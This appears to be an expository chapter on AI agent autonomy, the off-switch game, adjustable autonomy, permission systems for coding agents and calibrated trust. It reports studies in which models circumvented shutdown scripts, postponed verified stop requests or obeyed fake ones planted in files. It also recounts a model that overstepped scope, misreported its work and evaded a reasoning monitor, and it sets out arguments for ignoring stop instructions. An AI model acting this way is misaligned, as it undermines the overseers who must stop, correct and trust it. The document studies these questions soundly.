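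The agent may also know things that the person does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to be of an old or a new type, and only the assistant knows which. Running it is worth the following number of points, and not running it is worth 0:

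| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average over the four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 point. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though the user makes no mistakes and the assistant aims only to help.

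If the assistant said which type of code it has, the user could run it only in the two good cases, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it can tell a perfectly rational person everything it has observed. But an advanced agent may have observed far more than a person could take in. In some of their examples, giving the person more information, or allowing a limited message between the two, makes the agent defer less in the best joint policy.

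*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions whether an agent would want the person's information. The off-switch result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to receive the information, because the evidence could mislead it. In complicated cases, exact updating also takes more computation than any real computer can do, and an agent that knows this may sometimes have reason to refuse free information.

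Neth's other objection applies even to an ideal reasoner. An assistant called Rob thinks that a hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 points to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking it at once is worth 40 points on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

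In this case Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but not to be bound by it. If ε is 2 per cent and Alice says no, there is still a chance of about 16 per cent that she would like the hotel. If she would like it, she would probably like it a lot, so booking it against her answer is worth about 2.8 points on average. So an agent can value information exactly as Good's theorem requires and still ignore an instruction to stop.

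Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake, if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people when designers fail to specify what they want, and specifying a robot's starting beliefs about what people want is probably just as hard.

A robot has more reason to ask its owner when the possible harm is large. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the letters are rubbish, but throwing away treasured ones would be worth −120 instead of −12, the owner can err up to 39 per cent of the time before asking loses its advantage. So a robot that takes the possibility of a disaster seriously will still ask. Neth's worry remains for a robot that has overlooked the disaster or thinks it almost impossible, and that is the robot people most need to stop. His objections show that uncertainty does not guarantee deference, though it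 can still make deference common.

### Building deference in

Deference that follows from an agent's own calculations may be fragile, so designers could require it directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an agent with five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the world and doing the task. No gain on the task can make up for a loss on deference. In the letters example, this is like subtracting 1,000 points for going ahead without permission, so the robot would wait however confident it was.

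Waiting for the owner loses value when the robot is right. If the robot is 99 per cent sure and the owner errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting loses about 0.9 points out of 9.8. That seems a small loss for a pile of letters, but it could be large for an agent that makes thousands of good decisions a day. The proposal does include a proof that the chance of a safety violation stays bounded if the agent learns each objective to within a small error. Much of the difficulty therefore moves to training, where developers have to teach an agent what counts as deferring.

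*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch game works only for an agent that already tries to serve a person's interests, and building such an agent is itself a difficult open problem. The paper instead proposes a method for converting any goal into a version that accepts updates. The resulting agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise pursue its original goal.

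Thornley's proposal uses the preferential gaps that he defended against money pumps. He wants an agent to prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent might prefer making ten deliveries in an hour to making five in an hour, but it would have no preference between being on for one hour and being on for two, so it would have no reason to resist shutdown.

According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in 2026, using small grid worlds. The agents collect coins and can press a button to gain extra time. They learned to choose almost at random between a short and a long run, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the run they chose. Thorstad calls the result a high "safety tax". If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 10, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 5.5, while an ordinary agent would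 always choose the long run and get 10.

Thorstad's criticism is correct about the coins, and he notes that Cullen and colleagues know about the problem. How much the problem matters depends on who controls how long the agent runs. If people decide when a delivery robot shuts down, the robot loses little by having no preference about it. The loss is serious for an agent whose job includes keeping itself running, such as a robot that has to recharge.

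Developers might also train deference like any other behaviour, by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* attributes to Paul Christiano the view that such training could plausibly make corrigibility stable. This claim is empirical, and the evidence so far comes from agents that are easy to stop.

### Telling current agents to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of attempts. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by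 also explaining how to comply. The models had also been told to finish the problems, so this suggests that conflicting instructions caused much of the resistance.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of work. They inserted a request to stop at ten points in records of 150 half-finished jobs and looked at each model's next move. The jobs came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The request had six wordings, from a plain "stop now" to a warning about the budget. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their authorised operator.

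When asked to stop, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The models were replying to a recorded history and had little opportunity to disable anything, so the test provides little evidence about the third step of Omohundro's argument.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check, and hid fake requests to stop in files that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The results on Terminal-Bench were as follows:

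| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

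Without the check, Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests to stop but resisted nearly all the fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. An owner wants neither pattern, because the first agent sometimes ignores its owner and any stranger who writes the right sentence can control the second. To defer reliably to its owner, an agent has to be autonomous from everyone else on the same matter, which is possible only if it can tell its owner from other people.

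On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of the SWE-chat failures were probably misunderstandings, since in 18.5 per cent of them the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. In about a quarter, however, the model put the task first. The models' explanations may not reveal what caused the behaviour, but some resemble the chess robot's reasoning on a small scale. Kimi K3, for example, verified a shutdown request and then postponed it on the grounds that its finished repair was still "unsubmitted".

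## Deciding when to hand a decision over

The off-switch game assumes that the person answers immediately and that asking has no downside. In practice, the person may be asleep, in a meeting or tired of questions. Somebody has to decide when the agent should ask, how long it should wait, and what it should do if no answer comes.

Researchers call an agent's autonomy "adjustable" if control over a decision can pass between the agent and a person during a task. Either side can start the transfer, as when a passenger grabs the wheel of a self-driving car or a delivery robot asks a person which parcel to carry first. Enoiu and Frasheri use the related term "adaptive autonomy" for agents that change their own level of autonomy to suit their circumstances. A fixed scale of autonomy can show who usually makes a decision, but not when that should change.

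### The assistants that cancelled meetings

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California began using a system of software assistants called Electric Elves. Each member had an assistant named Friday, which tracked their location, rescheduled meetings when they were late, ordered lunch and volunteered them for presentations. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version failed and what replaced it.

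The first assistants learned from their users. Whenever Friday faced a decision, it recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation, then asked what the user wanted and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, which are series of questions that lead to a choice. Friday used one tree to choose an action and the other to determine whether to hand the decision to the user.

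Early tests went well, but an assistant that had handed over a decision would wait indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues meanwhile sat in the meeting room, not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers therefore added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone if the user had not replied within five minutes. Performance improved, but when the assistants began running around the clock they made some dramatic mistakes:

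- Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- Another assistant postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, after it had overgeneralised from a few examples and the time limit had expired.

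Rationality, autonomy and adaptivity all failed here, and each failure made the others worse. The assistants adapted, but drew general rules from too few cases. The time limit then gave them more autonomy, although their judgment was no better than it had been five minutes earlier. They also ignored the trouble their choices would cause other people. The assistant that postponed a meeting 50 times was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but one long delay would have been much less of a nuisance.

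Changing one property at a time did not solve the problem. The time limit kept assistants from waiting indefinitely, but it did so by letting them act on bad rules. More learning might have improved the rules, but Scerri and colleagues thought this would take a very large amount of training data, some of which would presumably have come from more cancelled meetings.

### How long to wait for a reply

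The researchers replaced the fixed time limit with a calculation based on the expected quality of each party's decision, the chance that the person will reply by a given time, and the harm to everybody else from waiting. The expected quality reflects how often a party is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. The working system also took into account the disruption of interrupting the user, and treated a message to a mobile phone as more disruptive than a box on a computer screen.

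If the agent asks, waits up to time T and then acts alone, the expected value is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q(person) − W(t)] dt + R(T) × [Q(agent) − W(T)] − c

where p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is the quality of a party's decision, W(t) is the cost of waiting until t, R(T) is the chance that no reply has come by T, and c is the cost of interrupting.

Suppose an assistant has to tell four colleagues whether its user will attend a meeting at 3:00. A correct announcement is worth 10 points and a wrong one −10. The assistant is right 70 per cent of the time, so its own decision is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. The user is always right, so a reply is worth 10 points, but interrupting the user subtracts half a point. The assistant can ask at 2:50. Waiting carries no penalty until 3:00, after which each minute subtracts half a point for each of the four colleagues.

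Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took five minutes on average to reply at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the assistant has waited, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | User at desk | User away |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask, wait 5 minutes, then act | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Ask, wait 10 minutes, then act | 8.7 | 4.4 |
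| Ask, wait 20 minutes, then act | 8.2 | −10.4 |
| Ask and wait however long it takes | 8.1 | −92.1 |

The best plan in both columns is to ask, wait until the meeting starts and then act. A reply improves the decision by 6 points, and a user at their desk has about a one-in-five chance of replying each minute, so waiting a minute gains about 1.2 points on average. Waiting is worthwhile before 3:00, when there is no penalty for delay, but not afterwards, when the penalty is 2 points a minute. If only one colleague were in the room, the penalty would be half a point a minute, so the assistant should keep waiting.

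The plan changes at 3:00 because waiting suddenly becomes more harmful. If every minute of waiting did the same harm and the chance of a reply never changed, a wait that was worth starting would always be worth continuing. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this, so an agent should sometimes leave a decision with a person indefinitely.

The calculation also explains why the five-minute limit failed. The researchers estimated that the limit worked well when Friday's judgment was about as good as the user's, and very badly when the user's was ten times better. If a wrong announcement in the example lost 100 points, as cancelling a meeting with the director might, acting alone would be worth −23 points. The assistant should then keep waiting for a user at their desk, even with four people in the room.

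### Buying time

An assistant can also change the deadline. If it has no reply by 3:00, it could postpone the meeting by 15 minutes so that colleagues can go back to work. Suppose this subtracts 3 points. A user at their desk has a 95 per cent chance of replying in that time, so postponing, then acting alone at 3:15 if there is still no reply, is worth about 6.7 points, compared with 4 for acting at 3:00. A user who is away has only a 22 per cent chance of replying, so postponing is worth about 2.3 points and the assistant should act at once.

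Scerri and colleagues call a planned series of such steps a transfer-of-control strategy. Friday might ask, wait, postpone the meeting, ask again and finally decide alone. To choose the steps, the new version used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and the probability of what happens next. A computer can then work out the best action for every situation, taking later steps into account. Each meeting had about 2,800 situations, which differed in details such as the time and the user's location. The model gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty, which ruled out another series of 50 postponements.

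Users could also set their own limits. Some forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime, and others insisted on making certain decisions themselves. These limits made the assistants more predictable without requiring anyone to understand the whole model. Combining all ten limits that users had set eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in one version of the model.

Between June and December 2000, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of meetings were delayed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays without being told to. According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated the four serious mistakes. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. But the researchers were evaluating their own system on about ten users, and they did not run the old and new versions side by side.

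The old assistants had generalised from users' past choices, while the new ones relied on the researchers' estimates of costs and reply times. The improvement therefore came partly from making the assistants less adaptive. A few users adapted instead and began arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

The model assumed that a user who replied would always be right. It also treated each decision separately, although Scerri and colleagues recognised that a user who received many requests would be less likely to reply promptly to any of them. With today's agents, a user who receives many requests may instead reply promptly without reading them.

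### What people let a coding agent do

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, users used to have to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people used these options. The researchers followed whole sessions of Claude Code. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, but could not link these calls into sessions.

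People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

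This explanation is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. They describe experienced users as a group, so the people who turned off approval may not be the ones who interrupted. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions have presumably been fairly satisfied with the product. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the shift may come from users changing a default they disliked. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interrupting.

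The agent also handed over control. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most commonly stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Asking more on harder tasks is consistent with the calculation if the agent's own judgment is worse there. But Anthropic notes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. A review by Rathnayake (2026) found that, across six fields including healthcare and finance, current agents often struggle to determine when to act, pause or involve a person.

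In the sample of tool calls, 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8 per cent of the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic was studying its own product and used its model, Claude, to do the classifying. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data, although they checked Claude's judgments against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human who was not there, so the true share of calls with a human involved is probably below 73 per cent. Some calls may have come from tests with nothing real at stake, and some may have had a human check that Claude could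 not see. Nearly half came from software engineering, where people can test a result before using it. The findings may not apply to medicine or law, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it.

### Approving every step

Requiring approval for every action protects the user only if the user reads each request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic made this mode the default on several of its subscription plans in August 2026.

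Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission requests. This alone does not show that they were careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands.

A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to Hyrax, a software blog that reports Anthropic's figures, human testers blocked 13.6 per cent of 1,053 such commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to individual commands, though they might also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design.

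Anthropic ran this comparison too, and has a commercial interest in the result, since it says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Testers may also be less careful than people protecting their own files. Still, the gap is large. If the two kinds of reviewer made mistakes independently, adding a person as careful as the average tester would reduce the share of dangerous commands that get through only from 11 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

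Willison agrees that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but says 11 per cent is still a lot to miss. He worries most about malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, because somebody may have written them to get past the safeguards. Auto mode does have a simple transfer-of-control strategy. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

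### Watching and stepping in

Instead of approving each step, a person can watch the agent work and intervene when necessary. Anthropic favours this approach and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action. Its evidence gives good reason to doubt that such a rule would work, but is much less informative about whether people are good at monitoring.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to think they are not. She discussed industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator took over if something went wrong. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, since they could copy down numbers without noticing what they were. Clicking "approve" on a permission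 request can become automatic in the same way.

An operator who notices a problem also needs the skill to take over and an understanding of what the process is currently doing. Operators lose skills they do not use, and they need those skills most in an emergency. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. A developer who interrupts a coding agent after 45 minutes similarly has to work out what it has changed before they can tell whether to undo it.

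Her argument applies only partly to the people in Anthropic's study. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most users had something to respond to quite often. But the longest turns, the top 0.1 per cent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic says newer models such as Claude Opus 5 can work for hours. As agents run for longer and fail less often, supervising them becomes more like the control-room work Bainbridge described.

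Monitoring also depends on having time to react. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. Where that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. An agent can send an email or delete a database much faster than a person can read what it is about to do, so the power to interrupt is little use for such actions unless the agent has to pause before taking them.

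It therefore makes sense to require approval only for actions that people cannot undo or that could do serious harm, and to let the agent carry out the rest under automatic checks. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, a person supervising 1,000 actions would receive about eight requests for those, few enough to read properly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends a similar division, with some actions forbidden altogether. It also suggests that agents confirm the goal before they start and save checkpoints so that developers can reverse mistakes. Recognising the dangerous actions in advance is difficult. The agent that removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list may not have distinguished the removal from any other change to a booking.

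There is still little independent evidence on how well these arrangements work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* hypothesizes, for others to test, that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it pay less attention to requests. If the second hypothesis is right, combining monitoring with occasional approval may give less protection than the two methods would seem to offer together. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) studied experienced developers who brought their own programming tasks to 40-minute sessions. Sessions of that length can show how people supervise agents, but they are too short to show what happens to people's skills over months.

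Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice on the job. Developers could likewise do some of their agent's work themselves, although this would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

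## What it takes to trust an agent

A person who checks everything an agent does saves little effort by having one, so at some point they have to trust it with decisions. Trust here means willingness to rely on another party when something is at stake. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen, 2017) applies this definition to an unmanned ground vehicle that has to leave a road network while a pursuer looks for it. The vehicle only occasionally learns where the pursuer is. Its operator trusts it to the extent that they would rely on it when the mission could fail, for example when it is carrying something valuable.

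Trust is the operator's attitude towards the vehicle. The vehicle is trustworthy for a mission if it would do what the operator relies on it to do, whether or not the operator trusts it. Israelsen uses the word "assurance" for any property or behaviour of an agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. For instance, the vehicle might report its chance of escape. An accurate figure helps the operator decide whether to approve the plan, but an inflated one makes the operator more trusting without making the vehicle any better at escaping.

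### Trusting too much and too little

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Suppose the delivery robot gets items to the right room undamaged nine times out of ten. A successful delivery is worth 10 points to the robot's owner. The owner could carry the item there without fail, but the effort would subtract 2 points, leaving 8.

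If the item is a bundle of papers, the worst the robot can do is leave it in the wrong room, for 0 points. Relying on the robot is worth 9 points on average, so the owner should use it. If the item is a vase, and dropping it loses 30 points, relying on the robot is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 points, so the owner should carry it. The robot must succeed more than 80 per cent of the time to be worth using for the papers, and more than 95 per cent for the vase.

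An owner who thinks the robot succeeds 99 per cent of the time will give it the vase and lose an average of 2 points per trip, which is over-reliance. An owner who thinks it succeeds 70 per cent of the time will carry the papers without its help and lose 1 point per trip, which is disuse. An owner with an accurate estimate will give the robot the papers but not the vase, so calibrated trust can be a reason to refuse an agent's help.

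Paul Robinette and colleagues demonstrated over-reliance in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, but it guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it lose its way a few minutes earlier. They may have assumed that a university would not let them come to harm, so the result might overstate how readily people would follow a robot in a real fire. But it shows that a recent failure need not reduce people's reliance.

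People can also give up on a system too quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well business students would do, using information from their applications. Participants could stake a bonus on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first experiment, about two-thirds of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the people, but those who had seen its forecasts had also seen its mistakes, and they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

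These experiments differ in many ways, including time pressure, so they do not establish when people will trust too much or too little. They do make it unlikely that experience with an agent alone calibrates trust. Lee and See also wanted people to distinguish between a system's functions when deciding how far to trust it, and to adjust their trust as its abilities change over time. An owner who did neither could be right about the robot on average and still hand it the vase when it was working badly.

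### Competence and willingness

Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust, like autonomy, as a relation. One party relies on another for a particular task that serves one of the first party's goals. On their account, the first party must believe that the other is competent to do the task and willing, so that it will actually do it. A homeowner might trust an electrician to rewire a kitchen well but doubt that the electrician will turn up on Thursday. Circumstances matter too, since even a skilled and punctual electrician cannot work in a locked house.

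If the homeowner thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the electrician can do the job, and a 60 per cent chance that a capable electrician would turn up, the chance that the kitchen will be rewired on Thursday is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57 per cent. More training for the electrician would hardly improve this.

For an artificial agent, "willingness" can mean a tendency to use its abilities for the task the user gave it, within the limits the user set. It does not have to involve feelings about the work. Believing that an agent is able and believing that it is willing require different evidence. Test deliveries show whether the robot can deliver. They also show whether it respects a closed bedroom door, but only if some of the deliveries would have been quicker through the bedroom. If an agent has never had anything to gain by breaking a rule, its past behavior is little evidence that it will keep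 the rule.

### How a good record goes out of date

People usually judge an agent by its record, which is reasonable as long as the agent and its circumstances stay much the same. Rationality, autonomy and adaptivity each give people more reason to trust an agent, but a change in any of them can make its record a poor predictor of how it will behave.

Knowing that an agent is rational lets a person expect it to succeed in situations where nobody has seen it act. An owner who knows that the delivery robot chooses the best route on its evidence can expect it to manage in a corridor it has never seen. But the owner can expect success only at the robot's actual goal, and a better planner may reach that goal in a way the old planner never found. A rational agent also responds to being watched if being watched affects its score. Suppose the robot loses points only for spills that its owner sees.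 It then has a reason to drive faster and less carefully when the owner is out, so a year of careful driving in front of the owner is no evidence of how it drives when the owner is away.

Autonomy gives an owner a different reason for trust, since an agent that follows anybody's orders is only as trustworthy as whoever instructs it next. But an agent's record under supervision partly reflects the supervisor. If an agent gets 10 of every 100 actions wrong and a person corrects eight of them, only two failures reach the outside world. If the organisation ends supervision because it sees only those two, all ten will get through, even though the agent is no worse than before.

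An adaptive agent may improve, so it is reasonable to trust it with a job it does not yet do well. Its old record can also understate how well it works now. An owner who stopped using the coffee robot after its first bad week in a new house might never find out that it had learned which doors were usually open.

The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the delivery robot has made 300 trips with hot drinks and never spilled one. If nothing about the robot changed during those trips, this is good evidence that its spill rate is below 1 per cent, because a robot with a higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of making 300 trips without a spill. The robot then learns that it can save time by turning sharply at the kitchen door. None of the 300 trips included that turn, so they provide very little evidence about whether it is safe.

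The owner could start a new record, but how long this takes depends on how often a fault would cause a spill. Suppose that one change in 20 introduces a fault, and that the robot never spills otherwise. If the fault causes a spill on one trip in ten, 16 trips without a spill bring the chance of a hidden fault below 1 per cent. If it causes a spill on one trip in 100, it takes 165 trips. At 20 trips a week, that is more than eight weeks. A robot that learns something new every week would have changed eight times by then.

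A good record is therefore not enough reason to trust an agent that learns faster than its rare faults appear. Shao and colleagues' simulated customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds but had become unsafe by round 60, so even a careful observer of the first 50 would have misjudged it. The owner needs a reason to trust the agent that still holds as it learns, such as a lid on the cup, a speed limit that the motors enforce, or a proof of the kind Gordon gave for certain changes to a plan.

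### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model it had planned to release in October. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the BBC the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

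In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, the new model was more competent but less willing to keep to its users' limits. Whether such an agent is worth using depends on how much harm it does when it oversteps. In an invented example, an older agent completes 70 per cent of its tasks and exceeds its authority in 2 per cent, while a newer one completes 85 per cent and exceeds its authority in 10 per cent. If each completed task earns 10 points and each overstep loses 100, the older agent averages 7 − 2 = 5 points per task and the newer one 8.5 − 10 = −1.5. The newer agent is the better choice only if an overstep loses less than about 19 points.

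The gain and the loss may have had the same cause. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Jain told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had to find a line between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult. An agent that meets an obstacle, such as a folder it cannot open, has to judge whether the obstacle is a fault to work around or a limit to respect. Training that rewards a model for working around faults could also teach it to work around limits.

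The inaccurate reports are a separate problem for trust. A user who wasn't watching relies on the agent's account to learn whether it overstepped, so an agent that conceals its overstepping makes its record look better than it is.

GPT-6.1 had a worse record than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. A customer who assumed that the next version would do as well would have been wrong. Astra had not learned anything in use, but because OpenAI had trained a new version, Astra's record was just as unreliable a guide to how the new one would behave.

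Even that record depended on the test. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated supply chain (the outside software that a target relies on). Both findings can be correct, because an agent may keep to its limits in office work and exceed them in a hacking exercise. Users therefore need to know how the agent behaves in work like theirs.

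On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. OpenAI seems to have reversed most of the earlier decline, though not in honest reporting.

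The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test, and in some tests was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores on such tests may therefore hide a decline. The scores alone do not show this, but the concern is reasonable, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real work if the model can tell the two apart.

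### The argument against full autonomy

If trust is this hard to justify, one response is to limit how much control anyone gives an agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents at all. Their argument has five premises:

1. Agents differ in degree. At each step up the five-level scale, from a model whose output the program only prints to one that writes and runs new code, the model controls more of what happens and people control less.
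2. The language models inside current agents are inaccurate and inconsistent, and more control gives their errors more ways to spread. A model that selects tools can select the wrong one, and a model that plans several steps can build later steps on an early mistake.
3. Risks to people therefore increase with the control that people give up, especially risks to safety, privacy and security.
4. At the first four levels, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can block dangerous actions in advance. An agent that creates and runs its own code can cause breaches they did not foresee, and might override human control.
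5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these risks, while agents that leave people some control offer a better balance.

A simple calculation illustrates the second premise. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes ten steps without an error about 90 per cent of the time, but 50 steps only about 61 per cent of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so it is pessimistic for an agent that checks its work.

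The third premise rests on a review of 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and truthfulness. Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, and considered how greater autonomy would affect each value. They concluded that risk rises with autonomy, as do some benefits, such as efficiency and help for users. Their conclusion about risk is an informed judgment about how things could go wrong. They did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

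The fifth premise is the easiest to dispute. Writing and running new code is now among the most common uses of agents, and many programmers would call it a clear benefit. Mitchell and colleagues also mention the hope that fully autonomous systems could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but reply that people should still keep some control over any system that powerful. Their reply is somewhat persuasive, since a system could do a great deal about climate change while remaining under some human control.

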